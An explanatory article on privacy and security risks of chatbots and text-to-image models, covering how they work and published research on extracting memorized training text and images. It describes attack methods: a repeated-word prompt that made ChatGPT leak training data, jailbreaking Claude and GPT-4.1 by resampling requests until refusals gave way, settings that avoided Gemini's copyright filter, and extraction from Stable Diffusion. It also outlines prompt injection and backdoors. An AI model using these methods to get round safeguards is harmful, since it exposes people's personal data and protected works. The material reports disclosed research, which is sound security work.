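# Privacy and security risks of chatbots and text-to-image models

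## How chatbots and image generators work, and what can be attacked

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney turn a written description into a picture. Both are generative models, which produce new text or images that resemble the examples they learned from. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

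The privacy and security risks of these models come largely from the features that make them useful. They learn from a large part of the web, including the personal details it contains. They also follow plain-language instructions, including some that they should not. Researchers have found models that reproduce private training data, produce harmful content, follow instructions planted by strangers, contain hidden triggers and reveal parts of themselves through their answers. The public knows about most of these weaknesses because the researchers told the developers and then published their findings. Each weakness belongs to a particular part of the system, so understanding it requires some idea of what that part does.

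### How a chatbot works

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

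In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the public web, and adjust its weights to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in the text. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. The model can lower its loss by learning grammar and facts, which also help it predict new text, or by memorizing passages word for word, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

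The training text is too large for anyone to read in full. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers therefore collect text from many sources and rely on filtering software to remove some of the duplicates, harmful material and personal data.

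Pre-training produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to help or to refuse. Safety training then teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse some requests. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. People also compared alternative answers, and a separate model learned to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to favour answers that this separate model scored highly. Safety training uses far fewer examples than pre-training, but they are of much higher quality. It does not reliably delete what the model learned earlier, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can try to bring back capabilities that developers had tried to suppress.

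A company that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, which is text that the software places before every conversation. It might tell the model to act as a financial assistant and be concise. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any later documents as one sequence of tokens. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services*, their survey of models sold as online services, that training can teach a model to prioritize the developer's words, but nothing enforces that priority. Vassilev and colleagues liken the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands typed into a field meant for data.

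Developers also put filters around the model. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Filters and trained refusals are both safeguards, meaning any measures inside or around the model that are meant to stop harmful or private output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

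Many chatbots can now fetch material and act on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Connected tools let the model search the web, send e-mail or run commands on a computer. An agent does this in a loop, with each result going back to the model so that it can choose the next action. These results join the same token sequence as the user's instructions, and may contain text written by strangers.

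People reach the system through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. How much an outsider can observe depends on the API. Some APIs return only text, while others also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to candidate tokens. These carry far more information than the text alone. Some providers also let customers train the model further on examples they upload. The same machines serve many customers at once and reuse earlier computations to save time, so one customer's traffic can affect how fast another gets an answer.

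Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Filters on the developer's servers then offer no protection, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

### How a text-to-image model works

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, whose weights have been public since 2022, is a standard example in security research. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

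A text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Stable Diffusion uses an encoder called CLIP, which accepts at most 77 tokens. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) contrasts this limit with the 4.7 billion weights of T5-XXL, an encoder used by some other generators. The central component is the denoiser, a network that removes noise. In Stable Diffusion, it has about 860 million weights and the text encoder has 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). To save computing power, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, which a decoder then expands to full size.

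Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training method that Rombach and colleagues adapted. The software takes a training picture x, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mixes picture and noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the settings that Ho and colleagues chose, the picture enters the mixture at step 500 with a weight of about 0.28 and the noise with a weight of about 0.96. By step 1,000 the picture's weight is below 0.01. The denoiser f receives the noisy picture xₜ, the step number t and the encoded caption c, and has to output the noise. Its loss is the squared distance between the true noise and its guess, where E stands for the average over pictures, noise and steps:

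L = E ‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The loss rewards the network for telling the noise apart from the picture. Because the proportions of the mixture are known, a correct guess of the noise also gives the clean picture by subtraction, so the network can score well only if its weights hold a good deal of information about what pictures with such captions look like. When the noise is light, the network can work out most of the answer from the parts of the picture that are still visible, but when it is heavy, the network has to rely on the caption and on what the training pictures generally look like. The loss does not reward originality, and storing training examples is a good way to score well, as it is with text. A network that had stored a training picture exactly, and could recognise it from its caption, could subtract it from the noisy version and find the noise almost without error.

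To make a new picture, the software starts with pure random noise and runs the denoiser on it. It subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the final step. The prompt guides every step through cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture use the most relevant words. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt usually gives a different picture each time.

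Commercial products add checks before and after the generator. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product refuses some requests before they reach the generator. A monitor model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and later the finished image, and can block either the inputs or the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, also describes checking the uploaded picture and prompt together to catch malicious edits. OpenAI trained that product on data from the public internet, business partners, users and human trainers, and says it filters the data to reduce personal information.

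Many newer image generators use a transformer, the network design behind language models, as the denoiser instead of the older U-Net. Rectified-flow models learn straight paths between noise and picture and need fewer steps (Taioli et al., 2026, *DiTailed*). *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, classes FLUX.1-dev as a flow model, Qwen-Image as a diffusion model and GPT Image as autoregressive. An autoregressive generator produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. A weakness measured in Stable Diffusion may therefore be absent from a current product or take a different form.

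### Safety, security and privacy

Safety concerns the harm that a system's output or actions can do. A chatbot that gives a working poison recipe to someone who plans to use it has failed at safety, even though it did what its user asked and nobody broke into anything. Security means protecting a system from an adversary who wants to control, disable or steal from it. Security has failed if an assistant deletes its user's files because of an instruction on a stranger's web page. Privacy concerns information about people, and a chatbot can violate it without an adversary, for example by giving out a private person's phone number in reply to an innocent question.

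*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists safety and privacy as separate objectives alongside the traditional computer security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A defense that serves one objective may not serve another. For example, teaching a model to refuse questions about poisons does not remove a phone number from its weights, and removing the number from the training data does not protect the model from a hostile web page.

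The categories overlap in use. Vassilev and colleagues class the theft of a model's weights as a privacy attack, whereas traditional computer security would class it as an attack on confidentiality. They also add misuse enablement, an attacker's goal that was not needed in earlier taxonomies, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on a model's output. When people deliberately try to overcome a model's refusals, whether those refusals hold becomes a question of security as well as safety.

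### Threat models and error rates

A claim that an attack or defence works means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Zhou and colleagues show how much threat models vary across lines of research. Researchers studying harmful requests assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while those studying planted instructions assume a well-meaning user and a malicious third party. Researchers studying encrypted computation distrust the provider itself.

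An attacker with black-box access can only query a model, while one with white-box access has its weights. For image generators, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe a black-box attacker who can submit any prompt but cannot control the random starting noise, and a white-box attacker who controls the noise and can run the denoiser on any picture. Many attackers have access somewhere in between, such as those who know a model's design but not its weights. Black-box attacks are the most practical because any customer can try them. White-box tests measure the worst case, but anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model whose weights are published.

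An attacker's power depends partly on access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues also ask whether the attacker can alter the training data, the documents the model reads while it runs, or the model's weights. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack specifically to defeat it. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is a much harder test of the defence than old attacks are.

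Many attacks and defences rely on a yes-or-no test, such as whether a request is harmful or whether a record was in the training data. Two numbers describe how good a test is. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the test catches. The false positive rate is the share of other cases that it flags by mistake.

The true positive rate and the false positive rate are both necessary, because real cases are often rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter has a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It stops 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

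Average accuracy can understate the risk of a privacy attack. Suppose an attack identifies 1 per cent of the people in a dataset, never names anyone wrongly, and answers "not in it" for everybody else. On a test set made up half of members and half of outsiders, it is right 50.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, yet it exposes the people it names with certainty. Measuring the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate reveals this risk.

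### Attacks before 2022 and what changed

Before 2022, most attack research dealt with classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed classes, such as spam or not spam. In the lecture *Safety Assessment of Large Generative Models*, Zhang describes adversarial examples, backdoors and membership inference as very well studied attacks from that period.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers demonstrated this on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks. A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small mark in the corner of a photograph. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. It began with genetic statistics,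 and it can do harm by itself. If everyone in a medical study has the same rare disease, for example, knowing that a person took part reveals the diagnosis. Model stealing, or model extraction, means recovering a model's parameters or abilities by querying it, which researchers have demonstrated against online prediction services.

Generative models have the same problems, and several of them are worse. A classifier returns a label or a few numbers, which limits what it can leak and the harm it can do, whereas a generator can output a page of its training data or dangerous instructions. The training data come from the open web, where anyone can add content and where people have posted personal details for purposes other than training models. Because these models are controlled in natural language, an attacker may need only a well-chosen sentence, and nothing separates instructions from data.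 The models are also now public products with vast numbers of users and, increasingly, access to those users' mail and files.

Defenders also lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers often have because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, none exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Most defences therefore rest on evidence that they seem to work, and a new attack can overturn that evidence. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort the known weaknesses of language models by the stage at which they arise. The following overview sorts them by the part of the system instead, and adds those of image generators.

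| Part of the system | Weakness found there | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning, backdoors | Someone plants examples that change the trained model |
| Weights | Memorization, extraction, membership inference | Answers reveal what was in the training data |
| Safety training and chatbot filters | Jailbreaks | A user obtains output that the safeguards should prevent |
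| System prompt | Prompt extraction | A user recovers the developer's hidden instructions |
| Retrieved documents and tools | Prompt injection | The model follows a stranger's instructions |
| Shared servers | Side channels | Timing or traffic patterns reveal other people's conversations |
| API | Model extraction | Answers reveal the model's parameters or abilities |
| Image denoiser | Extraction of images, failed concept erasure | The model reproduces training pictures, or subjects that its developer tried to remove |
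| Image filters | Filter evasion | Harmful pictures reach the user |

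## Extracting training text from chatbots

A language model has memorized a passage when its weights store enough of the passage for someone to recover it. Extraction means making the model output such a passage, verbatim or nearly so. Researchers have extracted contact details, news articles and almost entire novels, first from experimental models and later from chatbots sold to the public. It is fairly easy to show that a model has memorized something but difficult to measure how much, because the result depends on the prompts researchers try and on how long a match they require.

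### Two definitions of memorization

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) uses two definitions. In both, X is the training set and Gen(p) is the text the model generates from a prompt p.

- Extractable memorization: a string x in X is extractable if an attacker who has no access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
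- Discoverable memorization: if a training document contains a passage p followed directly by x, then x is discoverable if Gen(p) = x.

Extractable memorization is the training text that an outsider could get a model to reproduce. Measuring discoverable memorization requires the training data, so it is mainly a test for developers. They typically prompt the model with about 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. In early studies, many language models could complete roughly 1 per cent of their training data this way. Early real attacks verifiably recovered far less, about 0.00001 per cent of the training data of OpenAI's GPT-2.

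Researchers also need a minimum length for matches, because a model that writes "I am" reproduces its training data only in a trivial sense. To choose one, Nasr and colleagues compared the largest training datasets with news articles written after those datasets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, a little under 40 words.

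The length of a match alone does not prove memorization, because a capable chatbot will copy any sentence a user asks it to repeat, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires testers to run the same procedure on training text and on similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia articles from before and after the end of its training data. A training passage counts as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives almost all the unseen passages. In the paper's test, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly completed 10-token endings for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones, so roughly 24 per cent of the apparent extractions were false positives.

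Extraction also depends on chance, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. The probability that a model outputs a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage appears in about 60 per cent of attempts. At 0.9 per token, it appears about once in 200 attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a single verbatim extraction of 50 tokens may come with hundreds of outputs that are not verbatim.

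Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books and found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage could be evidence of memorization, because passages from a comparable unseen book scored even lower. Nobody could make enough attempts to see such a passage appear. They therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes this comparison with unseen text and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. By this standard, a model can memorize much more text than any attack will extract.

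### GPT-2 and the search for memorized text

Large language models can memorize particular passages completely, even if on average they predict new text almost as well as the text they trained on. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed this with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. GPT-2's loss on that text was only about 10 per cent lower than its loss on unseen text. Many researchers had assumed that such a small difference meant models memorized very little.

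They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third came from an empty prompt, a third had extra randomness in the first few words, and a third continued a few words of web text. They then had to work out which samples were copies, and, like a real attacker, they had no training data to compare them with. Their starting point was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text x of n tokens:

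P(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here f is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of one, the perplexity is 1, so a very low value may be a sign of memorization.

Perplexity turned out to be a poor guide by itself. Carlini and colleagues inspected 100 of the lowest-perplexity samples from each of the three methods, and found memorized text in 9, 3 and 39 of them. Many of the false alarms were a single phrase repeated over and over, which is easy to predict without any memorization. They therefore compared perplexity with the output of zlib, an ordinary file compressor:

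score(x) = log P(x) / z(x)

The number z(x) is the size of the text in bits after compression. A repeated phrase has a low perplexity, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so its score is not especially low. A web address full of random characters hardly compresses. If the model still predicts it well, its score is very low, and the address was probably in the training data. With this ranking, the number of memorized samples rose to 59, 46 and 67 out of 100. Most of the memorized text found this way was fairly common, such as licences and news headlines. Comparing GPT-2 with smaller versions of itself was better at finding rare strings.

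The team tried six rankings on the three sets of samples and checked 1,800 candidates by hand, using Google. OpenAI then searched the original training data to confirm the results, which came to 604 distinct memorized examples. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private people. One sample contained a person's name, postal address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number. The person had posted these details online as the contact for a software project, so they were not secret, but a chatbot could give them to anyone in any context.

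### How repetition made ChatGPT reveal its training data

The older attacks had worked much better than the 604 examples showed, because people could check only so much text by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the checking with a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in a dataset, which lets a computer look up a string much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. Depending on the model, between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings matched the training data exactly. For GPT-Neo 6B, this simple method recovered 35 per cent of the strings already known to be discoverable.

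OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues combined four large public datasets into 9 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and checked ChatGPT's outputs against that. They counted any overlap of at least 50 tokens as a match. This method undercounts extracted training text because it misses any that isn't in the four datasets. The team also searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 on the web, but only 70 were in the 9 terabytes.

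ChatGPT initially seemed safe from extraction. When the team asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model then available through OpenAI's API, to continue random snippets, only 0.02 per cent of its output tokens belonged to a matching string. The figure was 0.85 per cent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat training.

The team then asked the chat model to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then began producing text that no longer resembled a chatbot's answer. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was an exact copy of training data. For $200 in API fees, the team collected over 10,000 distinct memorized examples, the longest of them more than 4,000 characters. The examples included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code, a bitcoin address and an e-mail signature with someone's contact details. The team found no other production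 model on which the attack worked. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

To measure the privacy risk, Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, addresses, birthdays and similar details, then checked the 9 terabytes for any they found. Of the outputs, 16.9 per cent contained memorized personal information. Where an output seemed to contain personal details, they were genuine in 85.8 per cent of cases, so an attacker could have trusted most of them. These outputs came from the attack, and the rates would be far lower in ordinary conversations.

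An attacker could also find the memorized text without the 9 terabytes. Nasr and colleagues reused the zlib ranking, and a web search confirmed that more than 30 per cent of the outputs selected at its strictest setting were memorized. To estimate how much text remained, they used a statistical method that gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token strings. By analogy with GPT-Neo 6B, they guessed that the true number was in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text.

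The reason repetition worked is still partly conjecture. During pre-training, developers join many documents into one long sequence and put a special marker between them. The model learns to ignore everything before the marker and start afresh. OpenAI prevents users from entering this marker, but Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of a single token has a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, they found that the internal representation of a repeated token came to resemble that of the marker for the beginning of a text. This might explain why ChatGPT stopped behaving like a chatbot, but it does not explain why it leaked training data, since LLaMA also drifted away from the repeated word without outputting any.

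Another conjecture is that ChatGPT had memorized a lot of its training text. Companies often train a model for longer than is efficient to make it cheaper to run, and because good text is limited, this can mean going through the same text many times. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained in this way leaked more. They had no explanation for why the attack worked only with words that are a single token. After about 250 repetitions of such a word, the probability that the instruct model would repeat it again fell from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, but it could repeat words of two or three tokens thousands of times. The word "company" produced over 164 times as much training data as "know".

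### Why testing the finished chatbot is not enough

Nasr and colleagues now had a collection of strings that ChatGPT had certainly memorized, which outsiders normally lack. To check whether developers' standard test would have detected this memorization, they took the 1,000 longest strings, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and gave the chat model the rest as a prompt.

The chat model produced the exact ending in 3.5 per cent of cases and came close in another 4 per cent, with at most about five tokens wrong. The standard test would therefore have missed more than 90 per cent of these strings, even though the same model had output them when prompted differently. The instruct model had not produced these strings during the attack, but in the same test it completed 75 per cent of them exactly and came within five words of the true ending in 84 per cent of cases.

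OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, so the strings they have in common must come from their shared pre-training. Chat training changed when the model produced the strings but did not remove them from its weights. Nasr and colleagues suggest this is because pre-training usually lasts far longer than the training that follows, which is too short to make the model forget much.

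A finished chatbot can therefore score low either because the model memorized little or because its chat training keeps it from responding to that particular test. The test cannot distinguish between the two, and in the second case an attacker who finds a different kind of prompt can still extract memorized text. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by testing the base model, before safety training, but outside auditors usually cannot, because companies such as OpenAI did not release the base models behind their chatbots. The 75 per cent figure is not a rate for the training data as a whole, since the team selected strings that they already knew to be memorized.

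### Extracting whole books

The longest string in the ChatGPT attack was about a page or two of text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

The procedure had two phases. In the first, the team gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team jailbroke them by submitting many random variations of the request until one succeeded. If the model's continuation roughly matched the book, the team began the second phase, repeatedly asking the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book's text. They stopped when the model refused, reached the end or used up the budget.

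Over tens of thousands of words, a model makes small slips, so requiring an exact match would have been too strict. The team's software first found all the passages that the output and the book had in common, in the same order. It joined passages separated by no more than two words and discarded any result shorter than 20 words. It then joined passages separated by up to ten words and discarded anything shorter than 100. The score, called near-verbatim recall, is the number of matching words m in the remaining blocks divided by the number of words in the book B:

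nv-recall = m / |B|

The 100-word minimum is more than twice the usual standard, so coincidence is very unlikely to inflate the score. As a further check, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and none of the models could continue it. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of second phase |
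|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 0 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 0 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

This book was an extreme case. The team chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, but most experiments still recovered 10 per cent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words.

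Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models by how much they have memorized. They used different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and mainly reported the best single run. They jailbroke only two of the models. GPT-4.1's score is low largely because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The team recovered more text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. A fair ranking would need a much larger study with the same conditions for every model.

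### Recall after fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning, the further training that some providers offer to customers, can make a chatbot reproduce training text that it normally would not. They divided novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize the plot of each, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into full text. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt.

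The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, by the team's own measure, including single verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well when the team tested it on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the text came from pre-training, and that fine-tuning on real books had reactivated the models' recall of it.

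The 85 to 90 per cent figure is contested. It counts every word of a book that falls within a match of at least five consecutive words in any output. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that five words is far below the usual standard of about 37, and that anyone could write a phrase like "two cups on the table". A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, so many matches could occur by chance. The prompts may also give away part of the answer, because the summaries in them keep the order of events and often some of the author's wording. Liu and colleagues removed overlaps of five words or more between prompt and output, and compared the books with unrelated text to estimate the effect of chance. But that comparison cannot show how much the summaries give away.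 To measure that, they would have needed to run the whole procedure on books that the models had never seen.

The paper's breakdown supports part of this criticism. In the tests across authors, 76.6 per cent of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6 per cent were in matches of 50 words or more. But chance and leaking prompts do not explain all the matches. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 per cent on the same measure and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, passages of more than 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games*. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction, and notes that Rando and Tramèr had already recovered parts of *New York Times* articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT. There is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning restores recall, but the claim that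 it restores nearly a whole book holds for few books, if any.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test similar to the comparison between ChatGPT and the instruct model, but with a true base model. Meta has published versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The base model scored up to 92.0 per cent on the five-word measure and reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row. The chatbot version scored between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent. After fine-tuning on Murakami, its scores rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. The measure may inflate the scores, but it does so equally at every stage, and the drop and recovery are much too large to result from the way it counts.

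### What the defences leave in the weights

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data before the model is trained. It should reduce memorization, because models memorize text more readily when it appears many times. Nasr and colleagues found little benefit in Pythia, a family of open models that exists in versions with and without deduplication. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, deduplication lowered the estimated number of extractable strings by only about 5 per cent, from 4.37 million to 4.15 million. For the model with 6.9 billion, it made almost no difference. In both cases, the share of output that was memorized rose slightly. The team attributes the weak effect to the coarse method of deduplication.

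The creators of GPT-2 had also removed duplicate documents, but Carlini and colleagues still extracted training text from the model, including some strings that appeared in only one document. Famous books are a particular problem because people quote them on thousands of different pages, and removing duplicate files removes few of these passages. Liu and colleagues found that the number of ratings a book had on the website Goodreads was strongly correlated with how much of it the models reproduced (a rank correlation of 0.70).

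Refusal training changes a model's behaviour, but the experiments on ChatGPT and Llama suggest that it leaves most of the memorized text in place. It is also not entirely reliable. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 might refuse a request and then fulfil an identical one after a delay. Refusal training does make attacks harder, as the 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 show, and it may be enough to stop ordinary users from receiving copied text by accident.

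Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has an output filter for copyrighted text. When the filter detects a match, the API returns an empty answer. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the API also returned the book's name and the position of the match, and the filter lowered some of Gemini's scores. Ahmed and colleagues also ran into the filter in their book experiments, but found settings that mostly avoided it.

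A filter of this kind needs a copy of the text it is meant to protect. A company can keep an index of well-known books, but it cannot easily list every private phone number in its training data. If the filter returns an empty answer that names the book, it also confirms that the model was reproducing that book. The filter leaves all the memorized text in the model's weights.

Removing memorized text from the weights, or keeping it out, requires changing how the model is trained. The best-understood method is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model, but it slows training and usually makes the model less accurate.

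On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled in favour of GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters. The court held that song lyrics memorized in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unlawful copies even though they existed only as numbers in the models, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. OpenAI appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve, as reported in Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The case still had no final decision when the same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, according to Krone's *Juristische Niederlage für KI-Musikgenerator Suno*.

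## Extracting training images from image generators

Image generators also memorize some of their training pictures, and researchers have made them output near-perfect copies of photographs of real people. As in the attack on GPT-2, the researchers generated a huge number of outputs and then picked out those that were probably copies. A copy is harder to define for pictures than for text, and the definition affects how well a defence seems to work.

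### When a generated picture counts as a copy

For text, researchers can require a run of 50 identical tokens. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and a generator will hardly ever match all of them, even when a person cannot see any difference. Nasr and colleagues, in their paper on diffusion models, therefore accept a near match. A training picture x is extractable from a model f if some efficient procedure A, which does not receive x, can produce a picture x̂ = A(f) such that

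ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ

Here δ is a threshold, and ℓ is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures' d pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

An all-black picture is at distance 1 from an all-white one. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG produces a copy at a distance of only about 0.02 from the original. For Stable Diffusion, Nasr and colleagues set δ to 0.15.

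The definition leaves out some outputs that matter for privacy. When the team asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable portrait, but the portrait did not count because it was more than 0.3 away from every training picture.

A fixed threshold can also misidentify pictures as copies. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, nearly all the matches below the 0.05 threshold were blue skies or green landscapes, which look alike anyway. The team counted an output as a copy only if it was abnormally close to one training picture compared with its distance to the 50 nearest ones. They trained 16 models on random halves of the collection and generated about a million pictures. These included copies of 1,280 training pictures, 2.5 per cent of the collection.

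Most later studies use a score called SSCD instead of pixel distance. A neural network built for detecting copies turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar two lists are. Researchers usually treat a score above 0.5 or 0.7 as a sign of copying. SSCD can detect a copied layout even when the pixels differ, although *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) warns that it can miss fine differences in layout or style.

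How much copying a study finds depends heavily on how it measures copying. Researchers call a near-identical copy verbatim memorization, and a copy of only part of a picture, such as its background or a particular object, template memorization. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) generated 1,826 pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4 from prompts already known to trigger memorized images. Most of the copying was of layout, and only 39 of the pictures, showing five different images, were pixel-level copies.

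### Extraction from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues first attacked Stable Diffusion v1.4 with only black-box access. They assumed the attacker knew the captions of some training images, which was realistic because the training data were public.

The researchers first looked for pictures that appeared many times among the 160 million in the training data. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP to represent each picture as 512 numbers and looked for pictures with very similar representations. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, 175 million in all.

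The team then looked for copies without consulting the training data. If many of the 500 pictures generated from a caption are nearly identical despite their different starting noise, the model has probably memorized a training image. The team flagged a caption when at least 10 of its pictures were all nearly identical to one another. Ordinary pixel distance also grouped pictures that merely shared a grey background, so the team divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between tiles in the same position.

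Finally, the team compared the flagged pictures with the training data and found 94 within the threshold of 0.15. They then inspected the 1,000 most promising candidates by eye and found 13 more. The paper gives the total as 109, although the two figures add up to 107. The near-duplicate test could pick out 50 memorized images from the 175 million with no false positives.

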